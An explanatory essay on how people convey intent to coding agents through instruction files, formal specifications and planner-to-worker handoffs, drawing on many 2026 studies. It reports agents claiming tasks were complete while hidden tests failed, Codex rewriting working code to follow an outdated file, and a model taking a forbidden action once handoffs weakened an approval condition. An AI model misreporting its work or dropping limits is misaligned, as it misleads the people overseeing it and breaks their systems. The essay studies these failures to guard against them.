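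Other critics looked at the quality of the code. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm, which sells the tool that produced these scores, estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in well-built code. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, former Mozilla engineer Oliver Medhurst called the engine bloated and pointed to two others that do much more with about a million lines each, compared with FastRender's more than three million by February.

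Cursor replies that it never meant anyone outside to use the browser. That is a fair defence of the product but less so of the instructions, because Lin does not report asking for code that people could maintain, and the agents don't seem to have provided it unasked.

The browser is also not evidence that the task needed thousands of agents. Later in January, Willison described a basic page renderer that one engineer and one agent had built in three days with 20,000 lines of code. It was a smaller product, but the engineer could correct the agent at any time, whereas Lin had to anticipate everything before the agents started.

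### Where to write things down

People now write down what they want in several places, which differ mainly in which agents read the text and how long it lasts.

| Form | Who reads it | How long it lasts | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent that receives it | One task | "Move the checkout page to the new payment system" |
| Completion condition | The agent, and whatever checks its work | Until the work meets it | "Continue until every checkout test passes" |
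| Instruction file | Every agent working on the code | Until someone edits it | "Store all prices in cents" |
| Shared specification | Any agent that looks it up | As long as the project | The full rules for refunds on old orders |

A completion condition defines when the work is finished, so that the agent does not stop merely because it judges the work done. Users of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can set one with the command /goal. This addresses a problem in Cursor's early runs, where agents announced success prematurely. However, the agent may treat anything outside the condition as optional. For example, the condition "Every checkout test passes" would allow it to finish with the monthly renewals broken.

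An instruction file is a text file kept beside the code, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that agents load at the start of every session. Claude Code added support for the AGENTS.md name only in September 2026, according to the changelog cited in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), so some projects have kept both files. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,300 instruction files. About 70% contain implementation details and 62% contain commands for building and running the software, but only 14.5% mention performance. Most of these projects therefore rely on the assumption about speed that failed for Lin.

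Shared specifications exist because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Anything longer has to be stored where agents can look up the part they need. Cursor put copies of the web standards in the same folder as the code, and the agents often cite them in their code comments.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this approach. A team at OpenAI built an internal product in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged changes, and the team had grown from three engineers to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

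The team first put all the instructions in one large AGENTS.md file, but this failed. The file took up room that the agents needed for the task and the code, and it had so many rules that agents missed important ones. Some rules went out of date, and agents could not tell which ones still applied. The team replaced the file with one of about 100 lines that is mostly a guide to where information is kept. The details are in a folder of design decisions, product specifications and work plans, with a log of the decisions made during the work. Programs check that these documents are current and linked to each other, and an agent regularly searches for passages that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

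Lopopolo reasons that whatever an agent cannot access while it works does not exist for it. An agreement made in a chat has no effect on the agent until someone writes it into the folder. The same is true of the shop owner's emails to the accountant about old refunds.

When a document was not enough, the team enforced the rule with a *linter*, a program that scans code for violations. The team's linters rejected code in which one part of the product depended on another that it was not supposed to use. The error messages included repair instructions, so an agent received the rule when it broke it. The shop could use a linter to reject any call to the old payment company outside the refund code and explain why. More demanding rules need the formal specifications covered in the next section. The team deliberately left other choices open. For example, it required agents to check the format of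 incoming data but let them choose the library.

Even so, the agents copied weak patterns already in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents run scheduled searches for violations.

OpenAI sells Codex, and nobody built the same product another way for comparison. The engineers also wrote a prompt for each task, so their agents received much more guidance along the way than Cursor's. Lopopolo warns that the results depend on this project's structure and tools, and that nobody knows how such code will hold up over years.

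### Whether instruction files help

Controlled studies have found that instruction files do little to help agents complete tasks correctly. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent-model combinations on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agents worked with no instruction file, one generated by an agent, or one committed by the project's developers. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated files lowered it by 2%. Either difference could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised costs by 23% on these tasks, and developers' files raised them by up to 19%.

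*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without the file and 56% with it, while Codex passed 59% without it and 57% with it. The study was so small that it would have missed a 30-point effect almost half the time. Khatri also examined the runs that nearly passed and found that the agents had made engineering mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented.

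The evidence on whether instruction files reduce running time and token use is contradictory. Voria and colleagues cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents ran for 28.6% less time and used 16.6% fewer tokens in projects with an AGENTS.md file.

These studies do not settle whether instruction files convey intent. Gloaguen and colleagues measured success with tests, and they first rewrote each task description to include enough detail for an agent to pass them, so the instruction file had little left to add. They tested whether the file makes an agent a better programmer, and it mostly doesn't. A rule such as "store all prices in cents" is meant to convey intent, so the relevant question is whether agents obey it.

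Agents often follow the instructions in these files. In the same experiment, they used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Voria and colleagues wrote programs to check 2,053 individual instructions from real projects against the commits that agents had made. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit where they applied, 8.3% in only some of those commits, and 37.3% in none.

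These percentages are rough because half the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, and a manual review found that only 71% of the checking programs tested the right thing. But when Voria and colleagues kept only instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86% were still all or nothing. In a population, comparing the workers' output will not reveal an instruction that no agent follows, just as it will not reveal a shared misreading. Checking whether agents follow a few other rules will not help much either.

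McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested whether the layout of a configuration file affects how well an agent follows it. In 1,650 sessions, Claude Code had to begin every function it wrote with a particular comment. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines, moving the instruction within it, or splitting the text across several files made no detectable difference. But compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%, so an agent that starts at 90% would be down to about 79% after 15 more functions. The actual decline was less smooth, and much of it came within the first few functions. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, but it is a reason to give workers short tasks.

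This seems to contradict OpenAI's experience with its large file, but McMillan's instruction was trivial to carry out and did not compete with the task. The OpenAI team had trouble with important constraints among many others. Lopopolo does not give the length of the file that failed.

### How the usual advice holds up

Lin advises limiting instructions to what is specific to the project, such as how to run its tests, and leaving out what models already know how to do. The experiments support this fairly well. Gloaguen and colleagues found that general overviews of the code did not help agents find the relevant files faster. Khatri's one sign of a benefit came from a project whose file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, which no model could know in advance. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter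 sooner, though this result comes from five tasks.

Lin also found that constraints work better than instructions. For example, "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than "remember to finish implementations". *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support, since the only individual rules that improved performance in its experiments were explicit prohibitions. However, randomly chosen rules helped as much as expert ones, so some of the benefit may come from having any rules at all.

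By contrast, *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed "use X" more easily than "do not use Y". They complied over 99% of the time when a constraint matched their habits, and about nine percentage points less often when it went against them. The two findings are compatible because one concerns how well the task turns out and the other how often the model complies. A prohibition may be worth including even if agents break it more often than any other rule. Naming the permitted alternative might help, though the study did not test this. The instructions in Lin's example also differ in more than grammar, since anyone can search the code for a TODO, while "remember to finish" leaves open what finished means.

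Two of Lin's other tips have apparently not had a controlled test. One is to give numerical ranges. Planners produced only a few tasks when told to "generate many tasks", but made much more ambitious plans when told to "generate 20-100 tasks". This is plausible, because "many" leaves the number to the model, which chooses cautiously. However, a planner might pad its list to 20 tasks when the job needs only 12. Testing this would take little compute, since one can count a planner's tasks before any worker starts.

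The other tip is to avoid checklists for large or difficult tasks, because agents focus on the listed items and neglect the rest. Lin's agents neglected speed because nobody had listed it, which shows why people write checklists anyway. A description of the purpose may cover more than a list of steps. For example, "Subscribers should not notice the move" covers the monthly renewals, which "move the checkout page, the refunds and the emails" leaves out. A list is more useful at the end, when someone has to decide whether the work is complete.

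### Conflicting and outdated instructions

People tend to correct agents by adding rules. In a survey cited in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), 78% of developers said they had changed their rules in response to an AI error, most often by adding a prohibition. Files that grow this way can contradict themselves. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) confirmed 16 cases in real projects. One file told agents to put new components in one folder and, a few lines later, in a different one.

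*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) created such a conflict by accident. Its 278-word instruction file included a rule to add *idempotency keys*, labels that let a server recognise a repeated request, so that a customer who clicks twice pays once. The file also instructed agents to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks did not mention these keys. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests barely changed. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

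In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests passed because it had written them to match its reading of the rule, so the work would have met a completion condition of "all tests pass". These steps came from only four small projects, each run once, so Codex might not read the rule this way again. The hidden tests also reflect Dhuri's own view of which instruction should take precedence, and a shop owner worried about double charges might well have preferred Codex's version.

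McMillan found no measurable effect from a second file that contradicted the first. The instruction in that experiment named an exact comment to write, while the contradicting text was a general rule about comments, so the agents may have followed the instruction because it was more specific. Whatever the reason, it is risky to assume that every agent will resolve a conflict the same way, especially in a population that mixes models.

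An instruction can also become wrong when the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after the first version. To see what agents do with an outdated file, Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project.

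The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly did what the file asked. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' reliance on the file to training. Developers train models to rank instructions above text they read through a tool, which protects them against malicious commands hidden in web pages. Agents receive the file as an instruction but read the code through a tool, so this training would lead them to follow the file.

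They then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation and to report every inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working code. People can also use the reports to find which lines to correct. At Cursor's pace, a file could be outdated before the run ends, so they would have to correct it quickly.

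In all of these projects, the code was right and the instruction file was wrong. The shop's move is the opposite case, because most of the existing code still uses the old payment company until the move is finished. A rule that puts existing code above the instruction file could therefore lead the workers to use the old company again.

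## Turning intent into statements a machine can check

Voria and colleagues found that agents often ignore written instructions. If a program can check a rule, nobody has to rely on 500 workers to obey it or read all their work to find out whether they did. Lahiri calls the automatic translation of a person's informal intent into checkable specifications *intent formalization*. Rather than formalizing everything, Lahiri recommends starting with a few checks at the points where agents are most likely to misread a request, and using stronger specifications where mistakes are more serious.

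### From tests to complete languages

Lahiri describes four levels of specification, which differ in what they guarantee and what they cost.

| Level | What a person or model writes | How a program checks it | What a pass guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | An input and its expected output | Runs the code on that input | The code is right for that input | Finding inputs that reveal mistakes |
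| Code contract | A condition on every result, in an ordinary programming language | Evaluates the condition whenever the code runs | Every result so far meets the condition | Slower code, and errors show up only when they happen |
| Logical contract | A condition with terms such as "for every item", in a language made for proofs | Proves the condition before the code runs | Every possible result meets the condition | Expertise, and proofs that may not succeed |
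| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a small language for one kind of task | Generates the code from the description with a verified compiler | The code matches the description | Building the language and compiler first |

Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". A language model will typically write a program that keeps one copy of each number, but the person may want to drop every number that appears more than once. The request also leaves the order of the result open. That makes at least five readings:

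| Reading | Result for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Result for [4, 1, 4, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy, in the original order | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [4, 1, 3, 2] |
| Keep the last copy, in the original order | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [1, 4, 3, 2] |
| Keep one copy and sort | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| Drop repeated numbers, in the original order | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 3, 2] |
| Drop repeated numbers and sort | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |

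The first input, which Lahiri uses, distinguishes programs that keep one copy of a repeated number from those that remove every copy. It is a weak test of order because its numbers are almost sorted already. The second input gives a different result for each reading, so one test is enough to tell the readings apart. With an input such as [1, 2, 3], all five programs would pass the same test.

A test demands one exact output, which is too strict if the person doesn't care about order. A contract can leave order open. Lahiri's contract for dropping repeated numbers has two conditions: every number in the result appears exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input is in the result. For the first input, the contract rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] and accepts both [1, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 1]. But it also accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither condition limits how often a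 number appears in the result. Counting closes this gap:

- Keep one copy: for every x, count(x, result) = min(1, count(x, input))
- Drop repeated numbers: for every x, count(x, result) = 1 if count(x, input) = 1, and 0 otherwise

A program can use one of these formulas as a code contract by evaluating it after each run. The formula is a logical contract if a verifier proves it for all possible lists. To keep the original order, a person can add that x comes before y in the result exactly when the first occurrence of x comes before the first occurrence of y in the input.

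SQL, the usual language for querying databases, illustrates the last level, although ordinary database software is not proven correct. In SQL, "SELECT DISTINCT" keeps one copy of each value, while grouping the values and adding "HAVING COUNT(*) = 1" keeps only the values that appear once. Neither guarantees an order unless the query specifies one. Lahiri's own example is 3DGen, in which agents translated the prose standards for 20 network data formats into a small language called 3D. A verified compiler then turned the 3D descriptions into C or Rust code. The proof covers only the step from 3D to code, so if an agent misread the prose, the result would be a provably correct program for the wrong format.

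### Confirming a specification with examples

Someone who cannot read a formula can still judge whether a few example results are right. TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, has a model write several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It shows the person one result at a time, such as "[4, 1, 4, 3, 2] becomes [4, 1, 3, 2]", and asks for "Yes", "No" or "Undef" (undefined). Each answer eliminates the candidates that contradict it. Three yes/no questions are enough to separate the five readings of "remove duplicates". The approved examples are kept as tests for later versions.

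In a study of 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84% and reduced the developers' mental effort. The tasks were small benchmark problems, and Lahiri notes that generating enough candidates becomes expensive for large programs.

TiCoder can only ask about readings that at least one candidate reflects, so it can miss a misreading that all the candidates share. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 500 hard logic problems into a formal specification three times. About 23% of the answers were wrong, but the three attempts disagreed on only seven problems. Comparing attempts therefore missed nearly all the errors, and comparing 500 workers would likewise miss a misreading they all share.

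Another approach is to score the specification by testing it on altered versions of correct results, the method that exposed the specification an empty list could satisfy. In Lahiri's terms, a specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct result, and its *completeness* is the share of altered results it rejects. For example, altering the correct result [1, 3, 4] for the first input could give [1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 3], the empty list, [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4]. Lahiri's two-condition contract rejects the first three and accepts the other two, so its completeness on this small sample is 60%. Accepting [1, 1, 3, 4] is clearly a mistake, but accepting [4, 3, 1] is a mistake only if the person cares about order, which no automatic measure can determine.

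Imperfect specifications can still be useful. Of several hundred real bugs in Java projects, contracts written by language models caught one in eight, including some that an established tool had missed.

### Rules about the order of events

Tests and contracts describe results, but many limits on agents concern how they reach those results. The shop owner may want every new version of the checkout page approved before an agent deploys it. A deployment without approval breaks this rule even if the page works.

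*Temporal logic* can express such rules precisely. The most common form, *linear temporal logic* (LTL), describes sequences of events that never end. An agent's run does end, so *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a version for finite traces that De Giacomo and Vardi introduced in 2013. At each step of the trace, basic statements such as "deploy" are true or false. Four operators connect the steps:

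- X p: p is true at the next step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q: q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

With ¬ for "not", a plain formula for approval before deployment is

¬deploy U approve

The trace "test, approve, deploy" satisfies this formula. The trace "test, deploy, approve" violates it at the second step. The formula also has a side effect, because it requires an approval to happen at some point. A run that ends after testing, with no deployment at all, would violate it. If the owner only wants to prevent unapproved deployments, the formula needs an alternative (∨ means "or"):

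G ¬deploy ∨ (¬deploy U approve)

There is still a gap. A single approval permits every later deployment, including versions that the owner has never seen. The rule should apply separately to every version v:

for every v: G ¬deploy(v) ∨ (¬deploy(v) U approve(v))

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a language for rules of this kind. Its software collects the values that occur in a trace, such as file names, puts each one into the formula and checks the results.

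A program can turn any of these formulas for finite traces into a machine with a fixed set of states, called an *automaton*. For the last rule, each version starts as "waiting". Approval changes its state to "approved", after which agents may deploy it. Deploying a version that is still waiting permanently changes its state to "violated". The harness only has to store one state per version, however long the run is. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* also allows comparisons with numbers, so a rule could cap an agent's total number of tool calls.

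The harness can check the approval rule before each deployment and block the call if it breaks the rule. It cannot do the same for a rule such as G(search → F cite), which requires the agent to cite a source at some point after every search, because the agent may still cite one before the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez therefore block only calls that would definitely break a rule, and check the remaining rules at the end of the run. In their tests on artificial workflows, blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the agent repeated it, improved compliance for five of seven models. A stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations produced the worst compliance for four of the seven, because those agents had no chance to recover.

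### Rules about a whole population

Some requirements apply to a population but not to any particular agent. The owner may not care which agent deploys, as long as two never do so at once. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, developed a logic for such requirements on groups of robots. Its basic building block is

[φ, m]

which is true if at least m robots satisfy φ. The inner formula φ describes what a single robot does, and temporal operators outside the brackets describe how the count changes over time. "At most m" is the negation of "at least m + 1". With ∧ for "and", this gives the following rules for agents:

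| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| At most one agent is deploying at any time | G ¬[deploying, 2] |
| Two to five agents are always watching for failed payments | G ([watching, 2] ∧ ¬[watching, 6]) |
| At some moment, 500 workers are all paused together | F [paused, 500] |
| Each of 500 workers pauses at some point | [F paused, 500] |
| At some moment, at least half of N agents use the new refund rule | F [new rule, N/2] |

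The two rules about pausing differ only in the position of F. To switch off the old payment system safely, the owner needs all 500 workers paused at the same moment. The other rule would let them pause and resume one at a time. The last rule has the same form as an example in *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026), which requires at least half the agents to meet a condition at the same time.

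Counting keeps such rules short. Without it, the direct way to write "at most one of 500 agents is deploying" is to forbid each of the 124,750 possible pairs from deploying at the same time. The direct way to write "at least five of 500 agents are deploying" is to list about 255 billion possible groups of five.

A rule about numbers can still leave out part of what the owner wants. "At most one agent is deploying at any time" is true even if no agent ever deploys anything, so a separate rule has to require agents to deploy each approved version eventually. Counting also doesn't distinguish one agent from another, so it cannot express "no agent reviews its own code". Sahin and colleagues do offer an extension that counts only robots in a certain group, such as those with suitable cameras. For the shop, the group could be agents with permission to see customer data.

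"At any time" also assumes someone can tell what all the agents are doing at one moment. Robots move at uneven speeds, so Sahin and colleagues set a limit on how many steps one robot can be ahead of another. Their method then plans routes that meet the requirements under any delays within that limit. It can handle hundreds of robots if they all move in the same way and the inner formulas contain no temporal operators.

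These guarantees don't carry over to language-model agents, which choose their actions as they go instead of following routes planned in advance. A harness could still use the formula as a check. For example, if every deployment must go through a single service, that service can block a second deployment while the first is running.

### How well models translate

Few shop owners will write these formulas themselves, so a model has to translate their words. The lowest accuracy figures come from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing rules for agents. It reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning. In PDDL, a *domain* file defines the possible actions, and a *problem* file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A planning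 program then finds actions that lead to the goal.

Both figures come from one benchmark, *Planetarium* (2024), which covers stacking blocks, carrying balls with a robot gripper and painting floor tiles. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without examples, and the higher one is for the best model with additional training. GPT-4o's output looked valid about 95% of the time, so most of its errors would have passed a check of form alone. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low, which by their definition means the true figure is likely to be substantially different. They give the same rating to seven of the field's nine main claims.

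Newer results are very different. Vaccarino and colleagues tested 300 Planetarium problems and found that 58 had texts that contradicted their own reference answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 239 of the other 242 right on its first attempt. Two errors in how the benchmark generated its texts spoiled half of all its floor-tile problems. In the sample, contradictory texts could lower a score by at most 19 percentage points, so they probably explain only a small part of GPT-4o's failures. Smaller models still score poorly. Qwen3-Coder 30B got 15% of the 300 problems right.

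Models also do well when they only have to translate the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their video game testing company. Most of the writers had no experience with PDDL. Given the domain file and a list of objects, six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half the goals could not be expressed with the available terms, and the correct response was to say so. The models still wrote a formula for two to four of these 45 goals.

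Accuracy is lower on harder tasks. Sonnet 4.6 got the right answer for only 40% to 62% of the problems in two sets of scheduling and other constraint puzzles, even though a wrong specification counted as correct if it happened to produce the right answer. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on translating 5,900 English sentences into temporal logic. A translation counted as correct if exactly the same traces satisfied both it and the reference formula. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68% without examples and 69% with them, and GPT-5.5 scored 63% and 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but sentence length mattered much less.

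Bayat and colleagues generated their formulas at random, some with up to 80 parts, so most real rules should be easier to translate. But when they turned the sentences into instructions for a robot, such as "reach the blue region", Opus 4.7 translated only 48% correctly. For these instructions, the model also has to work out which basic statement each phrase refers to. An agent's rules have the same problem, since "deploy" could mean uploading a page, making it public or sending customers to it.

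The benchmark also contained errors. Models had paraphrased the reference sentences, and human reviewers had to rewrite 29% of the paraphrases. The rewrites raised average scores by nine to eleven percentage points, so some of the apparent translation errors came from errors in the English sentences.

Tools also help. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that writes both PDDL files from a plain description, runs a planner on them and repairs whatever fails. Its plans worked in simulation for 89.6% of 106 problems, compared with at most 45.3% for adapted versions of earlier translation methods. The score measures whether the plan works, so a specification with a harmless error still counts as a success.

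These results support using models to translate short rules in a known vocabulary, and models released since these tests may do better. But a specification usually contains several rules, and even with better models, each additional rule lowers the chance that all of them are translated correctly.

### Precise but wrong

When a formula misses the intent, a checker can report no violations in a plan that is unsafe, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance. Suppose a model translates "every deployment needs approval" as

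G(deploy → F approve)

This requires an approval after every deployment, so an agent could deploy a broken checkout page on Friday and get approval on Monday. Several models made this kind of mistake in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), writing an if-then rule in the wrong direction. They also had trouble with a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen, often covering only the talking or only the listening.

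A rule can also pass because it never applies. If the agents' log records deployments as "release" but the formula counts agents that are "deploying", the count is always zero and the limit of one always holds. A report that a rule passed is therefore more useful if it includes how often the rule applied.

Bayat and colleagues' work with robots shows that the steps after translation can do little to correct a wrong formula. Their software could build a controller for nearly all the correctly translated requirements it supported, and every controller met its formula. If a requirement were mistranslated, the software would build a controller to meet the wrong formula in the same way.

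In a population, enforcing a wrong rule can be worse than having no rule. If workers guess separately, most of them may guess right, but a harness that enforces the wrong formula blocks those workers too. (Enforcing a correct rule has its own cost, since in one study that Dantas and colleagues cite, blocking unsafe actions left agents completing few tasks safely.)

The evidence for the obvious safeguard, having a model review the specification, is poor. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accepted a PDDL specification only if a planner could solve it and a model acting as critic approved it. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, 58% of the Planetarium problems passed, but only 42% matched the reference in meaning. The benchmark's contradictory texts may explain some of these mismatches. But when Rosa and colleagues compared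 24 specifications with the original descriptions by hand, the critic's verdict matched theirs on only 13. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful specifications and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. A stronger critic would probably do better. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) relies partly on such a critic when it turns agents' written instructions into access rules that software enforces.

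Reviews can also damage good specifications. Vaccarino and colleagues found that when models reviewed and rewrote their own work, they broke 11.8% of the correct specifications, which was more than they repaired. Ordinary programs were better at finding errors. They checked, for example, whether a specification declared as many objects as the text mentioned, whether its goal was reachable and which requirements contradicted each other. A model then repaired the specific fault, and the system kept the new version only if the programs found fewer problems in it. This method broke 1.3% of the correct specifications and raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points over the first attempt. It mainly fails to detect missing requirements, because a specification can run without them.

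People can catch missing requirements, but not reliably by reading the formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how researchers and learners read temporal logic and found several common misconceptions. Bayat and colleagues instead turn the formula back into English for the user to confirm. They use fixed grammatical rules because a model might describe what the user wanted instead of what the formula requires. They have not yet measured how often users notice a wrong translation, and the English is complicated when the formula is.

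Examples may work better, as they do in TiCoder. Given two possible formulas, a program can combine their automata and find the shortest trace that satisfies one but not the other. For the two versions of the approval rule, one such trace is "deploy, approve". The owner then only has to answer the question "May an agent deploy a page first and get approval afterwards?"

Some intentions have no adequate formula. "Subscribers should not notice the move" depends on what subscribers notice, which no log of charges and refunds fully records. Balyo and colleagues prompted the model to explain why it could not express a goal instead of writing a formula that comes close. The shop's owner would learn from such an explanation which wishes a person still has to check.

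## Passing a task down through planners and workers

If the harness enforces a rule, the rule applies to every worker no matter how a planner words the task. Everything else the owner wants reaches the workers only through the planners' wording. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for building personal agents in which the planner gets back only the worker's result, without the reasoning behind it. According to the paper, this keeps the planner's context small, but whether the worker gets the right task depends on how well the planner writes it.

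### One request at three levels

Suppose an agent has interviewed the shop's owner and written a short brief. A root planner receives the brief and hands subscriptions to a second planner, which gives one job to a worker. The three texts might look like this:

| Recipient | Text it receives | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Root planner | "Move the shop to the new payment system. Do not change live subscriptions before Monday, because the old company is billing them this weekend. If time runs short, working renewals matter more than the new checkout page." | Nothing |
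| Subscriptions planner | "Move subscription billing to the new payment system. Avoid changes to live subscriptions before Monday." | The reason for the limit, and the priority of renewals over checkout |
| Worker | "Convert the subscriber records to the new company's format. Take care with live subscriptions." | The date, and the ban itself |

Each text is a reasonable summary of the one above it. But the worker could carefully convert the live records on Saturday and still cause the weekend's billing to fail.

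The missing reason can do damage by itself. Suppose the old company reports each payment to an address on the shop's server. A worker that had been told about the weekend's billing would leave that address alone, even if nobody had mentioned the address. The missing priority matters when planners compete. The checkout and subscriptions planners may both need the shop's only test account with the new company, and neither has been told that renewals should go first.

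### Limits that lose their force

In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a limit during a handoff. Their tasks were invented office requests, each with one unmet condition, such as a missing security approval for sending a document to a vendor. A reviewing agent first identified the condition correctly. A model then wrote the handoff, and another model, which could not see the full policy, chose an action.

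When the handoff carried the condition unchanged, the second model never took the forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval for someone further down the chain to handle, the condition was weaker or missing in 76.7% of cases, and the model took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened or removed the condition in 97.2% of cases, but the model took the forbidden action in only 31.9%. The text often still mentioned the approval, but one handoff, for example, described it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

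The experiment shows that a limit can stop working even when it still appears in the task, so searching a worker's task for the word "subscriptions" would not reveal the problem in the shop. The rates do not measure how often planners weaken limits in ordinary work, because Sun and colleagues chose rewordings that put pressure on the condition, the acting model worked under a policy that did not treat caveats as obstacles, and a single response simulated the whole chain of summaries.

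Planners can also add false information to a task. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) tested four models on requests for lists of facts, such as the publication years of five books. The models worked either as a single agent that searched the web for every item, or as a planner that gave each item to a worker that could search. When the list included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 as planner asked its worker for the release year of the song of that name. The worker answered 2015, which is right for the song but not for the novel.

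For facts older than the models' training data, the single agent and the planner with workers both averaged 77% accuracy. For newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the planner with workers 66%. When GPT-5 had to delegate and told its workers what kind of work a new title was, it named the right kind only 6% of the time. The shop could have the same problem if the new payment company recently changed its rules, because a planner might write tasks based on the old rules it remembers.

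### How the losses add up

Suppose each restatement preserves the relevant intent with probability p. The intent then survives n restatements with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.95, it survives four restatements about 81% of the time. In the shop, the four could be the brief, the two planners' texts, and the worker's summary of its task partway through a long job.

The calculation assumes that the restatements are independent and that nobody restores what an earlier text dropped. The first assumption is doubtful because the planners are often copies of one model and may all drop the same kinds of limit. Overlapping losses would raise the chance that everything survives, to 95% at most. If the losses never overlapped, the chance would be 80%, so the figure calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case for this value of p.

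If 500 workers are at the bottom of such a chain, 93 of them on average lack part of the intent. Losses near the top affect the most workers but take the least work to prevent. Making sure that the brief loses nothing takes one careful reading and raises each worker's chance of receiving the full intent from 81% to 86%. The same improvement at the planner's last step would require checking 500 texts.

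Two remedies change the formula. If the worker also reads the original request and recovers a share r of whatever its task has lost, its chance becomes

pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)r

The alternative is to check every handoff. If a check repairs a share c of the losses but spoils a share f of the sound texts, the chance after n restatements is

[p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c]ⁿ

The table uses p = 0.95 and assumes that either remedy catches 80% of losses.

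| Arrangement | Intact after 4 restatements | Intact after 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 81% | 60% |
| Worker also reads the original request | 96% | 92% |
| Check at every handoff, with no false corrections | 96% | 90% |
| Check at every handoff that spoils 11.8% of sound texts | 59% | 27% |

In the experiment by Vaccarino and colleagues, models reviewing their own work broke 11.8% of correct specifications, the rate used in the last row. Those were formal specifications, so the rate for plain task descriptions may be quite different. But losses are rare at p = 0.95, so there are many more sound texts for a check to spoil than bad ones to repair. With these figures, a check does net harm once it spoils more than about 4% of sound texts.

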